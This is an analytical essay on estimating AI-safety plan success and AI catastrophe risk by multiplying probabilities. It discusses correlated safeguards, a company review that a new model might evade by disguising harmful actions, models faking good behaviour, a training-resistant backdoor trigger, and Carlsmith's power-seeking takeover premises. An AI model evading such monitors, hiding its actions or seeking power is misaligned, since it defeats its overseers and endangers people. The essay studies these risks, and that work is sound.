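Such a number needs a reason. A safeguard that works only 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. So 300 straight successes are fairly good evidence that a safeguard works at least 99% of the time in circumstances like those of the test, and about 150 are similarly good evidence for 98%. Other conditions can warrant a high number without trials. If the new model can act only through a single gateway, and engineers have checked that the gateway sends everything to the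 reviewer, the company might reasonably give its third condition 99%. It has no comparable evidence that the new model cannot disguise what it is doing, so a low number for that condition may be as well justified as a high one for another.

The planner should write down a direct estimate of the plan's chance of success before assigning a probability to any of the conditions. Anyone who sees the product of those probabilities first is likely to anchor on it, and the direct estimate will then not be much of a check on it. In a group, people should write down their estimates before discussing them, which Kaufman's six participants did not do.

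Suppose the manager's direct estimate was 60%, but multiplying the five conditions at 80% each gives 33%. The conditions would have to average about 90% for the product to reach 60%. The manager can check whether any of the probabilities should be higher, or whether the plan could succeed without one of the conditions. If so, the product was too low. If the manager finds no reason to raise or drop any of them, the 60% probably came from how convincing the plan sounds, and it should come down.

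## Allowing for dependence between conditions

The manager could keep the 80% estimate for each of the five conditions and still reject the 33%, because that figure also assumes that the conditions are independent. Nothing in the five estimates supports this assumption. If it is wrong, the true chance of success could be much higher or much lower than 33%.

### The widest possible range

Even if the manager knows nothing about how the conditions depend on each other, the plan's chance of success can't exceed 80%, the chance that any one condition holds. It reaches 80% if the conditions always hold or fail together.

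The manager can find the lowest possible figure by adding up each condition's 20% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of the five fails is at most this sum, and equals it if no two conditions ever fail together. The sum is 100%, so the chance that all five hold could be as low as zero. This would happen if there were five equally likely futures and a different condition failed in each. Every condition would then hold in four of the five futures, but all five would never hold together.

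The same reasoning works for any list. If the conditions have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest p

For five conditions at 80% each, the range runs from 0 to 80%, which is too wide to help much. It narrows quickly as the conditions become more certain. At 90% each it runs from 50% to 90%, and at 98% each from 90% to 98%. A planner with strong evidence for every condition therefore needs to know little about dependence. At 98% each, multiplying as if the conditions were independent gives 90.4%, close to the bottom of the range.

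The bounds can also expose contradictory estimates. If two conditions are each 80% likely, there is at least a 60% chance that both hold, so the probability of one given the other is at least 75%. A manager who gives each condition an 80% chance, but gives the second only a 50% chance if the first holds, has to change at least one of those estimates.

### One fact behind several conditions

To get a narrower range, the planner needs some idea of why the conditions would hold or fail together. Often the reason is a common cause, a fact that affects several of them. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each of the five conditions has a 95% chance of holding. If alignment is hard, each has a 35% chance. Suppose also that the conditions are independent once we know whether alignment is easy or hard.

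Each condition is still 80% likely overall:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

But the chance that all five hold is now:

0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ = 0.58

The plan's score rises from 33% to 58% even though the five separate estimates stay the same. Nearly all of the 58% comes from worlds where alignment is easy, because where alignment is hard, each condition has a 35% chance of holding and all five hold only about once in 190 times.

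The chain rule gives the same answer. Each condition that holds is evidence that alignment is easy, which makes the next condition more likely.

| Conditions already known to hold | Chance that alignment is easy | Chance that the next condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 89% | 88% |
| 2 | 96% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

Multiplying the last column gives 58%. A planner who supposes that the other four conditions hold and still writes 80% for the fifth is overlooking how much they would learn about alignment from those four successes.

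The chance that all the conditions hold depends on how strongly they are correlated. For example, alignment might be equally likely to be easy or hard, with each condition 95% likely to hold if it is easy and 65% likely if it is hard. Each condition is then again 80% likely overall, and the chance that all five hold is 44%.

A common cause may also affect only some of the conditions. In the company's plan, the difficulty of alignment mainly affects the first two, that the older model recognises harmful actions and that the new model cannot disguise them. The other three depend more on how the company behaves. If the original 75% model links only the first two conditions, and the other three are independent, the plan's score is 36%. If a separate fact, such as whether the managers take safety seriously, links the other three equally strongly, the score is 46%. Both are well below 58%, so a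 planner who has found one common cause should check which conditions it affects before raising the plan's score.

A common cause matters even more when the conditions are unlikely. If three conditions are independent and each has a 5% chance, the chance that all three hold is 1 in 8,000. If instead the first has a 5% chance and each later one has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the joint chance is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80.

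This could happen if there is a 10% chance that the critic's whole picture of AI is wrong. Suppose each miracle has a 50% chance if the picture is wrong and no chance if it is right. Each miracle still has a 5% chance overall, and the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5³, which is again 1 in 80. The plan now needs the picture to be wrong, which is unlikely, and then three events that each have even odds. A single mistake in a model like Yudkowsky's could easily make several of its forecasts wrong.

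The same dependence lowers the chance of success when only one of several ideas has to work. If each of Yudkowsky's 60 ideas for making neural networks transparent had an independent 5% chance of working, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would work. If they all depended on one condition that had a 10% chance of holding, that chance would be only about 10%.

### Conditions that exclude each other

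Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose a plan needs an AI that is capable enough to do alignment research but too weak to be dangerous, and each property has a 50% chance. The product is 25%, but if every system capable enough for the research is also dangerous, the true chance is 0. Nobody could discover this conflict by studying the two 50% figures separately. Yudkowsky made essentially this objection to the narrow assistants he discussed with Shah.

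Most conflicts are probably milder than this. Conditions often compete for the same time or money. For example, reviewing every action slows the product more than reviewing a few, so the company is less likely to keep the review going. If the third condition holds, the fifth might have a 75% chance instead of 80%. The chance that both hold is then 60% instead of 64%, and 60% is the minimum for two conditions at 80%. There is no such limit when both conditions are doubtful, so a conflict between them can make a plan impossible.

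### Why early surprises should count for more

In principle, the chain rule accounts for dependence between conditions, but Yudkowsky thought that people who try to follow it still adjust too little. In the LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), AronT thinks that critics of multiplying many probabilities put too much weight on alternative routes, and that the results come out low mainly because people underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated.

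One problem is that people apply the same general beliefs to several stages. Someone who thinks change usually comes in sudden jumps may use that belief to judge both how hard alignment will be and whether a misaligned AI would take over. If they then suppose their first judgment was wrong, they correct it but not the general belief, which still shapes their later estimates. AronT illustrates this with correlations among the estimates of reviewers of Carlsmith's report, but gives them almost no weight as evidence.

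The more original part of the argument concerns disagreement with other people, which is often why someone calculates a product like this. If the early stages go as the other person predicted, that is evidence for their whole view, including what they expect at later stages. We should then trust them more, even if nobody understands their reasons.

AronT compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should be much more reluctant to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the three trades failed for unrelated reasons and the trader has learned nothing new about how to value Boeing.

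Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A sceptic's own model gives a plan a 20% chance at each of four stages, independently, while an optimist's model gives it 90%. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the optimist's model is the right one, and so gives the first stage 27%. Each success is 4.5 times as likely on the optimist's model as on the sceptic's. After three successes, the optimist's model has a 91% chance of being right, and the sceptic should give the fourth stage 84%. The chance that all four stages succeed is:

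0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 0.067

A sceptic who assigned 27% to every stage and multiplied would get 0.5%, less than a tenth of the correct figure, even though each 27% already allows for the chance that the optimist is right.

This argument is easy to abuse, because after any surprise somebody will have predicted it. If 100 people guess the results of three coin tosses, about 12 of them will get all three right. The sceptic therefore has to decide whose predictions to watch before knowing how the early stages turned out. The early predictions also have to be relevant to the later stages. Correctly predicting that companies would spend heavily on AI is little evidence that somebody can judge whether alignment is easy.

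AronT was about 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct. The argument gives a good reason to raise later estimates after assuming early surprises, but how much to raise them depends on how much trust the rival deserved to begin with.

### What logical induction adds

AronT also supports the argument with a mathematical result about logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to statements of logic and revise them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea through a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the algorithm's probability for the statement is the share's price. Roughly, the algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking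 a limited amount.

Suppose an efficient program produces an endless sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which are consistent with each other and with the theory the inductor starts from. If Pₙ is the inductor's set of probabilities on day n, then as n grows:

Pₙ(φₙ | φ₁ and … and φₙ₋₁) → 1

An inductor conditioned on all the earlier statements being true eventually assigns the next one a probability close to 1, however improbable the statements are on their own. It needs no information about why the program produces them.

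The proof combines two theorems from *Logical Induction* (2016). The first shows that an inductor that supposes more and more of the statements to be true is still a logical inductor, but for a larger theory that contains the whole sequence as axioms, so every statement in the sequence is provable in that theory. The second shows that when an efficient program generates a sequence of provable statements, a logical inductor learns to give the nth one a probability close to 1 by day n, even if proving it would take far longer. *Logical Induction* compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

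A related theorem shows that the joint probability of an endless list of conditions does not have to be zero, if a simple rule generates the list. The standard axioms of set theory are one such list. Anyone who gave each axiom a 50% chance and treated them as independent would have to conclude that they have no chance of all being true. But if the axioms are consistent, a logical inductor eventually settles on a probability that the first n are all true, and this probability stays above some fixed positive number, however large n becomes.

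None of this gives a probability for a plan with five conditions, because the result describes only what happens in the limit and doesn't specify how long that takes. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one even if its probabilities are replaced with nonsense on any finite number of days, so an inductor's probabilities might not respond at all to the first million successes.

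The result also doesn't show that a source with a good record is reliable. The statements only have to be consistent, and the inductor supposes they are true without checking. The result concerns a source whose earlier statements were all correct, whereas real forecasters make mistakes. It does show that a reasoner can coherently come to trust a source without knowing its reasons, which is the least familiar step in AronT's argument.

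### Safeguards that fail together

When a plan needs every condition to hold, ignoring a common cause makes the plan look less likely to succeed than it is. But when a plan uses layered safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent harm, ignoring a common cause makes it look safer than it is, because a common cause makes all the layers more likely to fail together.

Suppose that the five items at 80% in the earlier example are now alternative safeguards, and the company needs only one of them to work. If they are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. If they all depend on whether alignment is easy, as in the 75% model, that probability is about 2.9%, or 1 in 34. The common cause that raised the chance of five successes from 33% to 58% also makes five failures about 90 times as likely.

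In the MIRI dialogue on security, Amber suggests encrypting a password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk, so that a thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt that key too, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be 1 in 10 million. But a thief who has already found the file and the first key has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, and can use it to get the rest. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that lets a thief read the disk this way, the chance of losing all seven keys is at least 1%. Extra layers can even create such a flaw, because the special code that hides the fourth key may contain a bug that exposes the disk.

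Coral is similarly unimpressed by somebody who applies twenty amateur codes in sequence, hoping at least one will hold. She says an intern at the National Security Agency would break the combination in an afternoon. She still approves of extra layers that don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. For example, restricting access to the disk helps if somebody has secretly broken the one-way hash. The two layers are useful together because they guard against different mistakes.

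### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence directly. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, working alone, write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

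Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once.

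The common failures were not confined to one university, and about half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not always true with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmers worked separately but on the same problem, and some parts of it were probably harder for everyone.

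Voting still made the software much more reliable, but not nearly as reliable as multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest. A single version failed on about 1 input in 1,400, on average. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three versions failed on about 1 in 25,000. If the versions had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 1 in 900,000.

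Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' own experiments had not tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs did test for it, and the programs again failed together more often than independence would predict. The original experiment covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works. They thought nobody should justify using it in life-critical systems with a calculation that assumes independence.

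More testing can't always settle whether it is safe to assume independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to assume it. Aviation regulators, for instance, have in practice looked for no more than one critical failure in a billion hours. Good evidence of that rate would require about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

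### When AI systems check each other

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs so easy to write. But language models may be even less independent than the students were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. The errors were correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture. This may be partly because some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so better models are more likely to choose them.

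*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15% of the variance in the error, whereas it would remove 67% if the errors were independent. These are not the newest models, but the finding that more accurate models share more errors is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve.

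The company's review may also be weakest when the new model is most dangerous. Suppose all five conditions depend on whether alignment is easy, so that the review has a 58% chance of working overall. Suppose also that the new model has a one-in-three chance of attempting harm if alignment is easy and is certain to attempt it if alignment is hard. The chance of an attempt is then 50%, the same as in the earlier example. If we treat the review and the attempt as independent, the chance of no serious harm is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58, or 79%.

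That is too high, because in half of the cases where the model attempts harm, alignment is hard and the review almost never works. The review has only a 39% chance of working when the model attempts harm, so the true chance of no serious harm is about 69%. The manager was right to raise the review's score to 58% because of the common cause, but would be wrong to use that score as the chance that the review stops an actual attempt.

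### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same circumstances. They start from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. If ten techniques each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

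Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven general conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- a variant in which another AI supplies the ratings, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

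These three share almost all their weaknesses. All of them could fail if AI capabilities became extreme or jumped suddenly, if models learned early to fake good behaviour, or if judging a task were about as hard as doing it. They are also vulnerable to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in many other areas. Finally, they could fail if models generalized dangerously from their safety training, a weakness Dung and Mai find in six of the seven techniques.

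The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals. It has few of the listed weaknesses. Iterated amplification, in which people split a task into parts for weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one, also has few, although Dung and Mai's table and text are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion could defeat it. Both techniques would be expensive or would produce less capable systems, so companies have strong reasons not to use them. This is another case of negative dependence, since companies are least likely to adopt the techniques most likely to work.

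Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining two other techniques. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It could miss a model that learned early to deceive, but it avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Dangerous generalization could still cause both to fail, and nobody has shown that debate works in practice or that the two are compatible.

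This analysis is a list of possible weaknesses, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They deliberately chose weaknesses that many techniques are likely to share, so some of the overlap comes from that choice. They also cite more direct evidence, an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which three standard training techniques together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger set off.

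We can know that techniques share a weakness without knowing how often they will fail together. Suppose three techniques share a weakness that has a 20% chance of mattering, and that if it matters, each technique independently has a 50% chance of failing. Each technique then fails 10% of the time, and all three fail together 2.5% of the time. If the weakness instead has a 10% chance of mattering but always defeats all three, each still fails 10% of the time, but all three fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai's table would look the same in both cases.

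Their practical advice doesn't depend on exact figures. They recommend that researchers often choose techniques that fail under different circumstances from the existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more frequently. Suppose a company has one safeguard with a 10% chance of failing and can add another. One candidate also fails 10% of the time overall, but has an 80% chance of failing when the existing safeguard does. Adding it reduces the chance of harm from 10% to 8%. A cruder candidate fails 30% of the time, whether or not the existing safeguard fails. Adding it instead reduces the chance of harm to 3%.

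## Arguments for catastrophe scored the same way

People also multiply probabilities to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. This matters for judging plans because multiplication tends to make an outcome look unlikely when someone writes it out as a list of requirements. Suppose a manager lists five conditions that the company's review needs in order to work and five that serious harm would need, and gives each condition a 50% chance. If the conditions on each list are independent, the review has a 3% chance of working, and serious harm has the same chance of happening. About 94% of possible futures satisfy neither list in full. A reader would count those futures as failures of the plan after seeing only the first list, but as safe after seeing only the second.

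### Six premises and a total of 5%

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones were true:

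1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
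6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%.

He doubted the second premise mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without the dangerous kind of planning. On the third, he expected full alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought testing would expose many problems before deployment. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the end of human control.

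Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. A change to the fifth premise could have had that effect, since raising it from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%. He had told Soares that he was thinking of revising that premise because a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power might occur together more often than he had allowed.

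He acknowledged the multiple-stage fallacy in the report, but pointed out that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. Forecasting the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. He made a similar point in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

### How much the number of stages matters

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worried that Carlsmith's final probability came mostly from the method of multiplying stages. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had argued from six premises in the main text and three in an appendix, and got about 5% both times. Soares noted that 5% is strikingly close to 4.4%, the geometric mean of 1.6% and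 12.5%.

The match is weak evidence that the number of stages had no effect on Carlsmith, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent. His probabilities ranged from 40% to 95%, so he was not simply writing 50% each time, which would have given 1.6% for the long argument and 12.5% for the short one. The short version leaves out the premise about incentives, so it should be at least as likely to succeed as the long one. Yet its three figures (65%, 35% and 20%) multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the long version. Carlsmith would attribute a gap that small to noise, but he also admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

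Another version in the appendix lists six reasons why humanity might be fine, any one of which is enough. Together they give about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Each reason's probability is 100% minus that of the matching premise, so the result could hardly have been different. Soares objected that because this version is disjunctive, middling probabilities make survival look likely, just as they make catastrophe look unlikely in the original.

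Soares then tested himself. He had given the premises of the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower total, and gave its premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, rounded to the nearest 5%, which multiply to 69%. The extra premise about incentives can't explain the drop, because he gave it 100%. About half of the drop comes from splitting the last of the three premises, which he had given 95%, into three parts that multiply to 90%. To keep the 95%, he would have had to give two of the parts about 97.5% each, which his rounding did not allow. Soares took the result as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy, and said his real estimate was higher than either total.

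This is one person's quick experiment, but it shows how the effect works. It also suggests that the number of stages explains only part of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. Going from three stages to six lowered Soares's total by about a tenth, while his 77% is about 15 times Carlsmith's 5%. Splitting lowers the total more for someone whose probabilities are closer to 50%, so the test may understate the effect on Carlsmith. Even so, the two disagree a great deal about individual premises. Carlsmith explained that he was more hopeful about many separate things, including how hard alignment is, how suddenly AI will advance and how competently society will respond. He therefore saw a substantial chance that many premises Soares thought more than 90% likely would fail, "and this adds up".

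### Links between the premises, and routes around them

Soares thought the later probabilities should usually be very high, because if the future has already matched the first two stages that somebody named in advance, there is probably some underlying force that will carry it through the rest. Carlsmith agreed with the principle and suggested that the force might be a fast or concentrated advance in AI, general incompetence in society, or Eliezer being "right about stuff in general".

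He doubted that the world itself links all the premises. How hard alignment is, for example, doesn't seem to depend much on when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds to it. So he thought a link between beliefs was the best candidate, similar to the one in AronT's point about trusting a rival whose early predictions come true.

This led Carlsmith to sketch a much shorter argument in his reply to Soares. It depends on how likely artificial general intelligence is by 2070, and how likely Yudkowsky and his colleagues are to be right that doom would probably follow. Carlsmith gives no probabilities for this version, but it can be used to check the 5% estimate from the six premises. If powerful AI has a 65% chance of arriving, and the pessimists think doom is 90% likely if it does, then a 5% total allows at most about an 8.5% chance that they are right (0.65 × 0.085 × 0.9 ≈ 0.05). Even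 that assumes there is no risk if they are wrong. Someone who finds 5% reasonable on the six premises, but would give the pessimists a 20% chance of being right, has to change one of the numbers.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how likely the fifth premise is if the fourth holds. Soares thought it nearly certain, while Carlsmith's 40% leaves a good deal of room for people to correct the problem. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so disasters of the smaller size would be rare, and he expected society to ignore the lesson if one happened. He wrote that Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he did not expect the world to respond by stopping gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought that if a rogue AI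 killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, there would be an extreme worldwide backlash, including bans on research. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but thought the scenario too specific to be likely.

Soares also expected some risk from routes that Carlsmith's list omits. People might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. Carlsmith added cases where alignment is easy but people blunder anyway. He doubted that such routes make up more than half of the total risk, so they could raise his 5% estimate to about 10% at most, still far below Soares's.

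### Setting the two lists side by side

Soares's remedy was to reconcile a conjunctive case for catastrophe with one for survival. His three illustrative conditions for survival have a 22.5% chance of all being true, and Carlsmith's six premises have a 5% chance. If no future satisfies both lists, about 72% of futures satisfy neither. Those futures count as survival under Carlsmith's breakdown alone and as catastrophe under Soares's alone.

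Reconciling the lists means deciding what happens in that 72%, and some of those cases are easy to settle. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that nobody can build the dangerous systems by 2070. Humanity doesn't need alignment to be easy in those worlds, at least before then, but many of them count as fatal under Soares's three conditions. Other cases should raise the risk estimate, because Carlsmith's six premises leave out worlds where people build the systems despite weak incentives and then lose control of them.

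The company can do the same with its review. The manager who wrote 50% for every condition has said almost nothing about the 94% of futures in which neither list is met in full. In one of these, staff might ignore a warning but the new model's harmful action fails by itself. Estimating the probability of harm in such cases will probably improve the forecast more than changing any one of the ten figures from 50% to 55%.

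### What the reviewers' answers had in common

Nine of the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a probability for each of the six premises. Their products ranged from about 0.00002% to 44%, so people can use the same list and reach very different answers, but five of the nine products were below 4%. Most reviewers' overall estimates closely matched their products, presumably because they had multiplied, so those estimates are not an independent check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, was an exception. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

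AronT converted the reviewers' probabilities to log odds and found mostly positive correlations among them. Reviewers who gave a high probability to the premise about alignment being hard also tended to give a high probability to the premise about disempowerment. AronT saw a similar link between the premises about strong incentives and high-impact failures, which he attributed to a general belief that society copes badly with powerful incentives.

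This is very weak evidence, as AronT acknowledged. The sample is small, and the correlations are not independent of each other. One unusual reviewer can also change a correlation a lot. Ten reviewers gave separate figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and the correlation between their log odds is about 0.9. Without David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% and 0.5%, it falls to about 0.7.

Still, the answers illustrate how correlated beliefs affect a product. Suppose somebody thinks that one of the nine reviewers is right about everything, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Averaging the nine figures for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures first and then averaging the nine products gives 11%, which is the correct answer because whoever is right about the early premises is also right about the later ones. Nearly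 three-quarters of the 11% comes from two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both gave high probabilities to almost every premise.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their answers. Carlsmith reports their medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

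| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. Their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for Carlsmith. Their low overall probability therefore comes from confident views about what would happen after things started to go wrong, not from a reluctance to use extreme numbers. Carlsmith was especially unwilling to defer to them on the last premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. Using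 his 95% for that premise would raise their overall probability from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The forecasters also gave an overall probability that all six premises are true. The median was 1%, about five times the product of the medians for the individual premises. This gap could arise even if every forecaster's overall figure was exactly the product of their own six, so it doesn't by itself show that multiplying lowers the answer. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 20% and 90%, another 90% and 20%, and the third 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the three individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%, and their median is 18%.

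The fair comparison is between each forecaster's product and the same person's direct estimate. The survey cited the multiple-stage fallacy as its reason for asking forecasters whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. The group medians of 0.2% and 1% don't show how each person's two estimates differed.

Another pair of questions was closer to a two-stage argument. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if that happened. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. This is higher than 1%, but having fewer stages may not be the reason. The estimate also covers another 130 years and does not require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's route.

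Carlsmith lowered his confidence in his own view only slightly after seeing the results. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his, and he had not found the forecasters' written arguments persuasive.

### Yudkowsky's charge in 2025

In 2025, Yudkowsky dismissed the 5% estimate in Carlsmith's report as a product of the multiple-stage fallacy. He said the report gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals by making and carrying out plans. Two commenters told him this was wrong, and he accepted the correction. The 80% is the chance of strong incentives to build systems with all three of Carlsmith's properties, which is a narrower category than agentic AI, and people can try to build something without strong incentives.

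One of the two commenters nevertheless agreed that the report suffers from the fallacy, and said he had thought so when it came out. He thought AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build this particular kind of system. He put the probability of such incentives at about 90%, or perhaps 95%, but no higher, because some other design might look more competitive by the time such systems became possible. Another commenter thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet on it, suggesting more than $1 billion a year of spending as the test. The first replied that he had meant something much larger than $1 billion. They disagreed partly because Carlsmith never made clear how strong the incentives have to be.

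Whoever is right, the second premise has little effect on the total. Raising it from 80% to 95% increases Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 6.1%, and raising it to 100% gives 6.4%. The objection that AI could take over without strong incentives matters more, because the product would then leave out the scenarios where that happens. But if Carlsmith's other five figures were the same with or without the incentives, removing the premise would also give 6.4%. A critic who wants a much larger total has to dispute the premises about alignment and disempowerment, or find routes to catastrophe that don't depend on those either.

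### A five-stage argument for low risk

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a similar calculation in reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An alignment researcher called Max quotes the figures in his reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The blogger listed five ways in which humanity might avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI, each with its probability if the earlier ones fail:

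- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10%.
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough without special effort: 70%.
- More sophisticated alignment methods succeed: 70%.
- People see a near miss, shut the systems down and ban them until alignment is solved: 60%.
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. This is close to the 3.1% that Soares's rule gives for five stages, although the chance of failure at each stage ranges from 30% to 90%. Bentham's Bulldog called a risk of this size insane and wanted the world to do much more about it.

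He also knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier failures, and that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply at all. He thought Trump's nomination was different because a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas with AI he saw real uncertainty at every step. Even if developers built misaligned agents and there were no warnings, he thought it far from certain that everyone would die.

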